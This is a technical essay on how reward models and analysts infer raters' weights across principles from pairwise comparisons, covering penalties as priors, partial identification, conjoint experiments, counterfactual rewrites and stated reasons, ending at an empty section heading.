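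When data do identify the weights, the influence of a reasonable prior fades as comparisons accumulate. When they don't, a decision can depend "even asymptotically" on the part of the prior that the data cannot revise (*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, 2026). Giacomini and Kitagawa found this when they reanalyzed a standard economic model of the effects of interest rates. When the model assumed only the signs of some effects, the usual results depended largely on the choice of unrevisable prior. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that several other applications have had the same problem.

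If an analyst assumes that warm and friendly have equal weights, and this is true, the data identify both weights as 1. A penalty can also return 1 for both without anyone assuming that they are equal, but returning a single answer this way does not identify the weights.

### What penalties choose

The two most common penalties are ridge, which adds up the squares of the weights, and lasso, which adds up their absolute values. Fitting the regression means finding weights that match the choices well and have a low penalty. The splits below fit the choices equally well.

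| Weight on warm | Weight on friendly | Ridge penalty | Lasso penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 10 | 4 |

Ridge again divides the weight evenly, giving 1 and 1. Lasso rules out the last row but penalizes the others equally, as it does any non-negative weights that add up to 2. (A real penalty would also pull the total slightly below 2, but it would split the smaller total in the same way.) *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves both results for linear regression.

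Changing the judge model's scale might multiply every warmth score by 1.1. The rater's choices would be the same, but they would now require 1.1 times the weight on warm, plus the weight on friendly, to equal 2. Putting all the weight on warm takes only 1.82, while putting it all on friendly still takes 2, so lasso's single best answer is 1.82 for warm and 0 for friendly. A factor of 0.9 would instead lead lasso to put all the weight on friendly. Ridge is less sensitive to the change in scale. With the factor of 1.1, it returns weights of about 1.00 for warm and 0.90 for friendly, so warm supplies 55% of the total effect.

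Someone relying on the lasso fit would conclude that this rater values warmth and doesn't care about friendliness, or the reverse, depending on a 10% difference in units. Standardizing the scores removes that difference but brings back the tie, which the software then has to break. *High dimensional data analysis (BIOS 7240)*, a set of lecture notes by Breheny, warns that a popular lasso algorithm gives different estimates depending on the order of the features. The algorithm adjusts one weight at a time, so if it starts from zero, the first duplicate gets the whole weight and the second has nothing left to explain. If the features were listed alphabetically, "friendly" would get the weight.

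Exact ties are rare with real scores. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) reviews proofs that the lasso solution is unique with probability one if the features come from a continuous distribution, even when there are far more features than observations. This is reassuring about the software, but, as in the rescaled example, a unique lasso solution doesn't reduce the number of weightings that fit.

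The elastic net, proposed by Zou and Hastie, combines the lasso and ridge penalties. It stops weight from jumping arbitrarily between near-duplicate features by pulling the weights of highly correlated features together. This is sensible for prediction, but it doesn't show which of the two features the rater cared about.

Zou and Hastie also explain how penalties correspond to priors. A ridge estimate is the most probable set of weights under a normal prior, and a lasso estimate is the most probable set under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Reporting only the most probable weights hides how little the analyst knows. For example, under a Laplace prior with a scale of 1, once the sum is known to be 2, there is a two-thirds chance that the weight on warm is between 0 and 2, with every value in that range equally likely.

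Sparsity can be a reasonable assumption about people, since a rater reading two long answers probably attends to only a few things. But how sparse a rater's weights are depends on the vocabulary used to describe them. In the earlier example of one preference in two vocabularies, the lasso penalty is 3 with "warm" and "brief" and only 2 with "personable and succinct" and "chatty", although both descriptions are of the same rater.

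### A language model's common sense

Neither penalty distinguishes a plausible reason for a choice from a silly one. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz and colleagues try to supply this missing knowledge with a language model, which has read a great many human explanations of human choices. Their method has five steps:

1. They sample 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
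2. The language model Qwen3-32B writes five reasons for choosing each option in a pair.
3. The model groups the reasons into about 50 themes and condenses these into 10 or 15 named dimensions, with a description of each end. In moral dilemmas, for example, the privacy dimension runs from "Public" to "Private".
4. The model judges which of two options is higher on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns these verdicts into scores.
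5. A ridge regression finds the direction in the options' embeddings that best predicts each dimension's scores.

No human choices enter any of these steps, so the dimensions are a prior in the strict sense. They matter because each embedding has 4,096 numbers. Twenty choices by one person leave at least 4,076 independent directions untested. The method projects each difference between two options onto the named directions, which gives a short vector $u$, and fits weights $\theta$ only for those. With ten dimensions, it minimizes

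$$-\sum_{t=1}^{20}\log P(\text{choice}_t \mid u_t\cdot\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2\;+\;\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term measures the fit to the choices and the second is a ridge penalty. The third pulls the weights towards $\bar\theta$, a set of weights computed from the person's own corrections. If the person has made no corrections, $\mu$ is zero.

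Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing movies. Everyone made 20 choices, and a third of the participants did nothing else. The others also saw three inferences after each choice, such as "You aren't into action intensity". One group could keep or remove each inference, and the other could change it on a five-level scale. The researchers then predicted each choice from that person's other 19.

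| Participants' task | Baseline | Gain in accuracy, dilemmas | Gain in accuracy, movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose only | Ten random directions | 8.1 points | 6.8 points |
| Choose, then keep or remove inferences | Named dimensions, no corrections | 4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Choose, then adjust inferences | Named dimensions, no corrections | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

All the gains are statistically significant, but the −0.7 is not significantly different from zero. The first row is good evidence that the named dimensions are useful, though the baseline is weak because ten random directions contain on average only about 0.2% of the variation between options, while the named ones contained about 15%. The researchers also drew the random directions only once and used them for everybody.

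Participants in the second and third rows also compared two summaries of their preferences, one of which used their corrections. All four groups preferred that one. Movie watchers who had kept or removed inferences had not improved the predictions with their corrections, but they still preferred the summary that used them, by an average of 1.07 on a signed six-point scale, compared with 0.47 for dilemmas.

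The gap between how much people like a summary and how accurate it is is probably wider than the table shows. The table uses penalty strengths that the researchers tuned afterwards by cross-validation, but participants read summaries produced with settings fixed before the study. At those settings, corrections improved accuracy on movies by 0.1 points in one group and 0.5 in the other, and neither gain was significant. Yet the group that gained 0.5 points had the strongest preference in the study, at 1.37. People may like a description because they helped to write it, or they may know their own taste and 20 choices are too few to show it. Either way, a person endorsing a list of weights is weak evidence that the weights predict what they do.

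The two parts of the prior behave differently as choices accumulate. Corrections helped most after a handful of choices, and by the twentieth the fits with and without them had moved closer together, as one would expect if the choices were gradually determining the ten weights. The restriction to ten dimensions stays fixed however many choices are collected, so if someone picks movies for a quality that the language model didn't name, the method will still attribute those choices to whichever named dimensions accompany it.

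#### Are the names right?

Wojtowicz and colleagues also compared the named dimensions with principal components, the ten directions along which the options vary most. These have no names and can be found without any knowledge of people. The named dimensions gave somewhat better predictions on dilemmas and about equally good ones on movies.

This accuracy is good for a method that people can read, but it is evidence for the ten-dimensional space as a whole, and the labels on the axes need separate support. As with "warm" and "brief" earlier, a model fitted without a penalty would be just as accurate if two unnamed blends replaced "privacy" and "efficiency".

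Some evidence supports the names. The named dimensions matched principal components while containing only about half as much of the variation between options (58% as much for dilemmas, 47% for movies), so the language model seems to have found directions that matter more than most to people's choices. People's corrections are better evidence. If someone removes the statement "You prioritize privacy" and the model then predicts their other choices better, the direction called privacy must measure something close to what that person understands by the word. The 4.5-point gain on dilemmas therefore supports the names more directly than the 8.1 points do, though the movie results are mixed.

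The evidence is weaker for chatbot responses. The method produced 15 dimensions, including conciseness, depth and sustainability, but the researchers didn't test them on people. These dimensions accounted for 6% of the variation between responses, which is 14% as much as 15 principal components accounted for. They also overlapped more than in the other domains. For example, the list includes both "actionability" and "practicality", which would be hard to distinguish using people's choices.

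### Simplicity, values and mistakes

Another natural assumption is that the simplest explanation is right. Any inference from behavior to values has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity cannot do this.

A person can be modeled as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions, including any biases. The person's behavior is then $p(R)$. Even if an analyst knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function is still possible, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the same behavior. If a machine then acts on the wrong reward function, the loss could be at least half as bad as the worst possible.

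A rater who always picks the longer response could fit any of these descriptions:

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Picks the longer response out of habit |
| To pick the longer response | Does what they want |
| To avoid the longer response | Always does the opposite of what they want |
| Accurate answers | Mistakes length for accuracy |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler descriptions does not rule out the first and third rows, which most people would dismiss. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the behavior can be used to generate it, so the shortest program for the behavior is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any such pair. The first three kinds of pair can be built by adding a few lines to a program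 for the behavior, so they are close to the simplest pairs possible. A description like the fourth also has to specify the person's mistakes, and human biases are intricate. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length of the description. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of a choice are $\beta(w\cdot d)$, which stay the same when both $\beta$ and $w$ change sign. A rater who values helpfulness and usually picks the response they like more therefore makes the same choices as one who hates helpfulness and usually picks the response they like less.

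Critics reply that the argument against simplicity would apply equally to physics. One could describe the universe by laws and initial conditions, or by an empty starting point and a "law" that lists every event. The list is built from the events just as the strange planners are built from the behavior, yet few physicists conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws. The comparison is imperfect, because physics may really have laws separate from its starting conditions, while it's less clear that a brain contains a reward function separate from everything else. For prediction alone, the division makes no difference in either case.

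A more damaging reply concerns the fourth row. Human values and biases could be complicated without any shorter program producing the same behavior. If people really do choose by pursuing values and making characteristic errors, then describing those values and errors could be the shortest program for their behavior, with the strange pairs slightly longer. This part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a conjecture, supported by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality, and it is the weakest step. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit of program, even a small difference in length could be decisive.

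But lengths also depend on the programming language, and switching languages can change them by more than a few bits. An answer that rests on a margin of a few bits therefore depends on the language, much as the lasso answer depended on the units. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much either, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that the planner that ignores its reward is about as fast as the behavior itself.

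They accept that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share beliefs, which they call normative assumptions, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people could not have learned these from observation alone. A few such assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data. The Bradley-Terry model makes one, that people choose what they value more often than not, so $\beta$ is positive. This eliminates the first and third rows of the table. It doesn't help choose between the second and fourth, which is the choice that matters for training a chatbot, because the model treats every consistent tendency as a value and so counts a tendency to pick longer responses as wanting length.

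Evidence about how a person decides can sometimes distinguish a value from a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice calls Bob's bet, either because she wants money and her cards are strong, or because she wants Bob to win and can tell from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a program, one could check whether it computes the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided its variable names are accurate.

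### Choosing a prior and reporting its effect

Giving every principle equal weight isn't neutral, because the result depends on the units used to score each principle and, as with a majority vote, on how often the list repeats a principle. Equal weighting is only a convention when the data don't determine the weights. A dataset can refute it if it includes comparisons that test the right trade-offs. In the three-principle example, equal weights predict ties in two comparisons that response A won.

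Expert judgment is more useful if the expert knows something about the raters that the comparisons don't contain, such as what their instructions said. Otherwise two experts may disagree, and no amount of data will resolve their disagreement. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. For such cases, *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) offers a compromise between relying on a single prior and allowing every possible one. The analyst starts with one prior for the part the data can't determine and also considers a range of alternatives to it.

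Common sense, whether a person's or a language model's, is the best of these assumptions at ruling out implausible explanations, and the gains over random directions suggest that it helps a lot when data are scarce. But it can also rule out explanations that are true. Raters respond to which answer came first or how quickly it loaded, and a language model asked for reasons to prefer a response is unlikely to mention either.

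Readers should be able to see how much of the answer came from the prior. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, recommend publishing the range of values that fit the data, and information about the part of the prior that the data cannot revise, next to the usual interval. The next table does this for the weights on warm and friendly, assuming that neither is negative and that the data have fixed their total at 2.

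| Belief about the split | Average weight on warm | 90% interval | Chance that warm outweighs friendly | Narrowing due to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | 1.0 | 0.88 to 1.12 | 50% | 88% |
| All splits equally likely | 1.0 | 0.10 to 1.90 | 50% | 10% |
| Expert favors warm | 1.5 | 0.96 to 1.89 | 94% | 53% |
| Any belief at all | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0% to 100% | 0% |

The first row uses the normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the third gives warm's share of the total a Beta(6, 2) distribution, with a mean of 75%. The last column is a measure from Giacomini and Kitagawa, defined as one minus the ratio of the interval's width to the width of an interval that holds for every prior. The second row's prior implies an even chance that one weight is at least three times the other, which an analyst might not believe, even though the prior may look neutral.

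The fourth row summarizes what the choices alone show about the split. Giacomini and Kitagawa call the ends of such a range the lower and upper probabilities. If the lower probability of a claim is 60%, its probability is at least 60% whatever anyone believes about the part that the data leave open. For "warm outweighs friendly", the range is 0% to 100%, so the data do not constrain its probability. For "the two weights add up to more than 1", both ends are 100%, so no prior is needed.

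Predictions should also be reported with their range across all the splits that fit the data. Suppose a new reply is one point warmer than its rival and one point less friendly, as a good message of condolence might be. The ridge weights of 1 and 1 predict that the rater will choose it 50% of the time, but across all the splits that fit, the prediction ranges from 12% to 88%. A reader who saw only the 50% might conclude that the rater would be indifferent, although the data include no comparison that tests this.

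With a finite dataset, the analyst must also allow for uncertainty about the choice probabilities, which the data do inform. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Tamer and Walker, 2026) puts the prior on these probabilities instead of on the weights. Applied to preference data, this would mean drawing many plausible sets of win rates and working out, for each draw, every weighting that reproduces them. More comparisons would remove the spread across draws, but not the range of weightings within each draw. For some draws, no weighting will fit. If this happens often, a weighted sum is probably the wrong model for these raters, and no prior on the weights will fix that.

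## Data and experiments that would separate the weights

An analyst who doesn't want a prior to decide how weight splits between two principles can collect comparisons in which those principles conflict. The Fisher information matrix measures how much a set of comparisons can reveal about the weights. For the Bradley-Terry model it is

$$I = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference vector of comparison $i$, written as a column, and $p_i$ is the probability that A wins. In large samples, the inverse of this matrix gives the variances of the estimated weights. A singular matrix has no inverse, which means that the comparisons leave at least one combination of the weights undetermined.

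### Pairs that pull principles apart

Take "thorough" and "detailed" again, and suppose that choices are close, so that $p(1-p)$ is about 1/4. If all four comparisons have the difference vector (1, 1), the matrix is singular:

$$I = \tfrac14 \cdot 4\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now replace two of them with pairs in which A is more thorough but less detailed, perhaps because it covers every part of the question in a line each. The off-diagonal entries cancel:

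$$I = \tfrac14\left[2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+2\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The next table also includes a design that changes one principle at a time. Collecting 10,000 comparisons instead of four, in the same mix of kinds, would divide every variance by 2,500.

| Difference vectors | Variance of each weight | Of their sum | Of their difference |
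|---|---|---|---|
| Four (1, 1) | Infinite | 1 | Infinite |
| Two (1, 1), two (1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two (1, 0), two (0, 1) | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Mixing the pairs makes the estimate of the sum somewhat less precise, because only half the pairs test it. Changing one principle at a time also separates the weights, but it needs twice as many comparisons for the same precision, because each comparison tests only one weight.

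The mixed design's matrix is diagonal only when $p(1-p)$ is the same for both kinds of pair. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the diagonal entries are 0.77 and the off-diagonal entries are −0.17, so the two estimates are slightly correlated, but the analyst can still recover both weights.

This design removes the ambiguity caused by correlated principles if those principles are on the list and the judge model scores them correctly. It does not remove the ambiguity caused by the noise scale, the units of the scores or the link function.

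### Conjoint experiments

Social scientists have the same problem when they ask people about things that differ in many ways at once. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) describes a study that varied an immigrant's ethnicity in a news article by changing the face, name and country of origin together. Nobody can tell which change affected readers, or whether readers were reacting to the education or religion they associated with that country. Hainmueller and colleagues call such attributes "aliased".

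A conjoint experiment avoids this by drawing each attribute at random. In July 2012, Hainmueller and colleagues showed 311 people six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates. They randomized eight attributes, including religion, profession, income and military service, so any correlation between attributes arose by chance. They use such data to estimate the average marginal component effect, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines as the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes, holding the others fixed and then averaging over their joint distribution.

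The estimate is valid under three conditions. A person's choice must depend only on the profiles on the screen, and it must not depend on which profile comes first. Researchers must also select the profiles at random, giving every combination of attributes in the analysis some chance of appearing. They can guarantee this last condition themselves and partly test the other two, for example by comparing people's first answers with their later ones.

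Estimating these effects requires no assumption about the combination rule, which is a big advantage over fitting weights. But the effects aren't weights, and they don't reveal the rule. For the rater who strictly prioritizes accuracy, then helpfulness, conciseness and friendliness, the four effects are 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 percentage points if each response has or lacks each quality with equal probability. A rater who adds up weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would produce exactly the same effects, so the experiment can't show whether the rater would trade accuracy for helpfulness.

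The effects also depend on the mix of responses. If 90% of the responses are accurate, most pairs tie on accuracy, so helpfulness decides more often. The effect of helpfulness rises from 25 to 41 points even though the rater hasn't changed, while the effect of accuracy stays at 50. Hainmueller and colleagues see this dependence as partly an advantage, because researchers can choose a realistic mix. Any report of the effects has to state which mix was used.

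An attribute can affect a rater's choices and still have an average effect of zero. If a rater likes brevity in summaries and dislikes it just as much in stories, the two effects cancel in an experiment with equal numbers of summaries and stories. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) makes this point in general and proposes testing whether an attribute matters in any way before estimating its average effect.

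A chatbot's response is harder to randomize than a table of attributes because some combinations may be impossible to write, such as a complete answer to a complex legal question in five words. Hainmueller and colleagues excluded similar combinations, such as doctors who had not been to college, from an experiment on immigration. They note that the data then can't support conclusions about those combinations without further assumptions.

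Texts also contain unlisted features. *MoCa* (2023) estimated how the listed factors in stories affected people's and language models' causal and moral judgments. It had to assume that the listed factors in each story fully determined the answers. It also used stories from earlier experiments instead of generating them at random, and acknowledges that this selection could bias the estimates.

### Rewriting a response

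Changing a single attribute of an existing response gives controlled variation in real text. If a rewrite makes a response one point warmer and changes nothing else, the difference vector is (1, 0, 0, …), and the log-odds of choosing the warmer version equal the weight on warmth times the noise scale. However, Hainmueller and colleagues warn that people who focus on a single difference may judge it differently than they would in a realistic choice.

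Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used rewriting to train reward models. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality.
2. The same model rewrites answers to be better or worse on one attribute, changing as little else as possible. Crome labels the better version as preferred.
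3. Crome pairs two existing answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, because neither answers it.
4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on them together with the original comparisons.

The table gives the accuracy of models that choose between two responses, all trained from Gemma-2-9B-IT on UltraFeedback. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. reWordBench changes the comparisons in RewardBench in ways meant to preserve their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code.

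| Training method | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons only | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

The three models score within about a point of each other on comparisons like those in training, with Crome last, but Crome leads by 8 points on reworded comparisons. One would expect this if the original data left open which attributes mattered and the new pairs narrowed the choice. In the Bradley-Terry version, Crome beat RRM by 2.0 points on RewardBench overall but lost by 3.3 on the benchmark's difficult chat questions.

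These results show that rewriting can change what a reward model learns, but they don't show what the UltraFeedback labels were based on. Crome assigns its own labels to the rewritten pairs, using a prior assumption that true quality depends only on the attributes that Gemini names. If a group of raters valued length for its own sake, the tie labels would push the reward model towards giving length no weight. To learn the raters' weights, an analyst would need the raters to label the rewritten pairs.

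#### When the rewrite changes something else

Language models asked to change one attribute of a text tend to change others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute they had asked it to change. To demonstrate this, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked for versions that began with a consonant. A reward model scored one review −7.6 before rewriting and −5.6 afterwards. The 2-point difference is almost certainly due to the typos, but a direct comparison would attribute it to the first letter.

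Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turned the consonant version back into one that began with a vowel, and this also scored −5.6. Both rewritten versions have clean spelling, so comparing them gives the correct effect, which is zero. Write $\text{Re}(y,1)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that has the attribute and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ for one that lacks it. For a response that starts with the attribute, the estimated effect on the reward $R$ is

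$$R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)).$$

As Reber and colleagues added typos to more of the words, the estimate from single rewrites became increasingly wrong, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. For well-known reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller length effects than a simple comparison of long and short responses. Some of the reported "length bias" may therefore come from other features of long responses.

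The proof for double rewriting assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the reward independently of everything else. The direction assumption will often fail. Suppose that, for a given rater, fixing typos adds 2 to a response's value and warmth adds 1. The rewriter always fixes typos. Whenever it adds warmth, it also adds a sentence, which adds 0.5, and it deletes the sentence when it removes the warmth. Comparing a cold original that has typos with its warm rewrite gives an estimate of 3.5 for the effect of warmth, instead of 1. Double rewriting compares the warm rewrite with a cold rewrite of it, and gives 1.5, because the typo corrections cancel but the extra sentence doesn't.

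Srivastava and colleagues face the same difficulty. Their theorem assumes that changing a quality attribute never changes a superficial one, but they acknowledge elsewhere that it can, as when making an answer clearer also makes it longer. The irrelevant questions in the third step are meant to address this. An analyst studying raters could instead score every rewrite on all the listed principles and use the actual difference vector, including the unwanted changes. This corrects only for the side effects that the judge model detects.

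The instruction's wording also affects which attributes a rewrite changes. Reber and colleagues point out that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" change different ones. Rewriting can't distinguish between vocabularies that predict the same effect for every edit, for example one with the terms "warm" and "brief" and another with "personable and succinct" and "chatty".

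### Asking for reasons

Raters can also explain their choices. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated robot arms in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. Each training comparison for the "pick" task showed the robot handling either a large red cube or a small blue one, and the label always favored the large cube. Size and color predicted the labels equally well, so the comparisons alone could not separate them.

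The ReCouPLe method adds a short reason to each preference label, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space that represents the robot's behavior. ReCouPLe then splits each representation into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it. Training requires the part along the direction to explain the choice, and penalizes any difference between the two options in the reward from the perpendicular part.

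The table gives accuracy on the pick task after training on two tasks. In the last two columns, the large cube is blue and the small one is red.

| Training method | Original colors | Swapped colors | Swapped colors, camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 95.3% | 60.0% | 16.7% |
| Reasons as an extra prediction task | 94.0% | 62.0% | 29.0% |
| ReCouPLe | 99.3% | 82.0% | 70.7% |

An accuracy of 16.7% is far below chance, so the reward model trained on images had mostly learned to prefer red. Doubling the number of comparisons to 2,000 per task raised ReCouPLe's accuracy on swapped colors to 91.3% but barely helped the models that lacked its decomposition. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe still scored 78.3%. But after training on four tasks, it scored 86.0% on pulling the cube with swapped colors, while a model trained on comparisons alone scored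 90.7%.

Hwang and colleagues wrote the reasons themselves, and all of them were true. The experiment therefore measures the value of honest, accurate reasons, which real raters may not give.

#### How a reason separates two weights

In another experiment, Hwang and colleagues generated varied reasons with a formula that also shows why reasons can succeed where choices fail. If A wins, the probability that the rater cites principle $j$ is

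$$P(\text{cites } j) = \frac{e^{w_j d_j}}{\sum_k e^{w_k d_k}}.$$

Suppose A is always one point more thorough and one point more detailed than B, and the weights are 0.5 and 0.1. The choices determine only the sum of the weights, 0.6. Suppose the rater also gives a reason whenever A wins, citing thoroughness 60% of the time and detail 40%. The log of 60/40 is about 0.4, which is the difference between the weights. The sum and the difference together determine both weights, even though every comparison has the same difference vector.

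The weakness of this method is that its formula may not describe how raters choose which reason to cite. For example, a rater might feel that thoroughness sounds like a more respectable reason, which adds 0.4 to the log-odds of citing it. Weights of 0.3 and 0.3 would then produce the same choices and the same cited reasons, so the data can't identify the weights unless we also know how the rater chooses reasons.

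#### Questions about one feature at a time

In the main task of *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), people choose between two mushrooms and also say which one's color they prefer, which one's size, and so on. Each extra answer shows the direction of a person's preference on one feature, which the overall choice doesn't. The extra answers don't show how much a feature matters relative to the others, so the overall choices are still necessary.

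People also described which features mattered, and the method treated any feature they didn't mention as irrelevant. It then swapped the irrelevant features between the two options and kept the label, which turned one comparison into several. In simulations and in a study of 36 people, the combination learned more accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary choices did, especially when only one feature mattered. People who answered the feature questions without giving descriptions took longer and found it harder to describe their preferences. Those who also gave descriptions reported no significant extra difficulty.

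It is risky to assume that a rater is indifferent to the principles they don't mention. Suppose the rater with weights of 0.45 on helpful, 0.40 on concise and 0.15 on cautious prefers A when it is one point better on all three, and says "because it's more helpful". Swapping A's and B's scores on the other two principles gives the difference vector (1, −1, −1). The method still labels A the winner, but the rater would choose B by 0.10. Peng and colleagues also note that swapping a feature such as toxicity between two texts may be hard in practice.

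The researchers gave the 36 participants reward functions to work from. The study therefore shows that people can report criteria they have just read, but not whether they know their own.

#### Are stated reasons true?

There is some evidence that people misreport what influenced them. In surveys studied by Graham and Coppock (2021), people asked how a piece of information had changed their attitude often appeared to report the attitude itself instead. A rater could easily make the same mistake by saying they chose a response "because it's accurate" when both responses were accurate. Analysts can catch this particular error because the two responses would have the same accuracy score.

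Graham and Coppock got much less biased answers by asking people what their attitude would have been if they had not known a piece of information. An analyst could similarly ask a rater, "Which would you have chosen if both answers had been the same length?" The analyst can then check the reply by rewriting one answer to match the other's length and showing it to the rater.

This evidence is about attitudes to information, not choices between texts, so it doesn't show how often raters get their reasons wrong. The PRISM survey is closer to this case, and its omission of length shows that a list of approved reasons can leave out a strong influence. Raters' reasons are probably best used to suggest which principles to test with new comparisons. Even taken at face value, they are better than nothing when two principles favor the same text in every comparison.

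### Choosing the next question

Rewriting every response for every principle would take a lot of work, so it makes sense to ask the most informative question first. Hwang and colleagues list several strategies from robotics for choosing it, such as picking the question with the greatest expected information gain or the one expected to rule out the most remaining reward functions.

If the rater never errs, a good question splits the set of admissible weights in half. In the three-principle example, a comparison with difference vector (0, 1, −1) does this. Ten exact halvings would leave less than 0.1% of the original area. However, a single mistaken answer permanently excludes the true weights.

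If the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, errors are expected and the best question is different. When only one principle differs, the information about its weight is $p(1-p)\,d^2$, where $d$ is the score gap and $p$ is the probability that the better response wins. This is largest when $p$ is about 92%. For a weight of 0.5, the best gap is 4.8 points, which gives about seven times as much information as a gap of one point. This assumes that the logistic curve is right for large gaps and that someone can find or write a response with the required scores.

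The MultiPref experiment by Pan and colleagues, described earlier, is a modest real-world test of targeted questions. They used each rater's earliest comparisons in which the criteria conflicted, but didn't check whether those comparisons would narrow the range of possible weights.

Some weighting fit 78 of the 80 raters, but this is weak evidence that raters use weights. Each rater made at most four comparisons, and with so few, some weighting will usually fit even a rater who doesn't use weights. Fourteen of the 78 also gave no definite preference in any conflict, so their choices ruled out no weighting. Without them, some weighting fit 64 of 66 raters.

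Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment with different limits on the number of comparisons, and counted the later comparisons that the weights settled and dominance did not:

| Most comparisons per rater | Raters whom no weighting fits | Later comparisons newly settled | Errors where the rater had a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62 | 5 of 61 (8%) |
| 2 | 1 | 92 | 12 of 89 (13%) |
| 4 | 2 | 110 | 16 of 106 (15%) |
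| 8 | 4 | 98 | 16 of 95 (17%) |

The procedure settled fewer cases with eight comparisons than with four. Under the additive model, an extra comparison can only shrink a rater's set of weights, and a smaller set never unsettles a case unless it is empty. The loss must therefore come from the two raters whose answers fitted some weighting at four comparisons but none at eight, for whom the procedure fell back on dominance alone. The rising error rate also suggests this, although the counts are too small to be sure. Better-chosen questions might settle more cases, but they wouldn't fix errors caused by raters who are inconsistent or don't add up criteria.

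Researchers also have to put the questions to each rater individually. Pan and colleagues found 23 comparisons in which four raters agreed on which response was better on each criterion, but the criteria favored different responses. In seven of these, raters still made opposite overall choices, and in four of those seven, even raters who had given identical scores disagreed. Their weights may differ, they may use different rules, or some choices may have been close to random. Asking each rater the same questions more than once, and letting raters say they are undecided, would help distinguish these explanations.

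To reveal a perfectly inseparable priority, such as treating two politicians alike, raters would have to see the chatbot's answers to both requests together.

### What changes the label and what the rater had in mind

Even a rewrite that edits only one attribute of a text can lead readers to infer changes in others. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) gives the example of telling people that an imaginary country is a democracy, which also changes their beliefs about where it is.

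Suppose that lengthening an answer without adding facts raises the log-odds of two raters, Anna and Ben, choosing it by 0.5 each. Anna enjoys longer answers. Ben doesn't care about length itself, but he wants accuracy and assumes that longer answers are more accurate. Anna and Ben could give the same results on any number of rewrites that change only length.

*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) explains why randomization doesn't solve this. The average marginal component effect is a total effect, which combines an attribute's direct influence with its indirect influence through what people infer from it, as when voters guess a candidate's party from the candidate's race. Separating the two requires knowing what Ben would choose if the long answer seemed only as accurate as the short one, and an experiment that varies only the text can't show that.

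An analyst could ask Ben how accurate each answer seems, or tell him that a fact-checker has approved both. If his preference for the longer answer then disappears while Anna's remains, that is good evidence that he was using length as a sign of accuracy. But if he doesn't believe that both answers were approved, he will keep choosing the longer one, and his labels will still look like Anna's.

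## How to score whether an account of the weights is faithful

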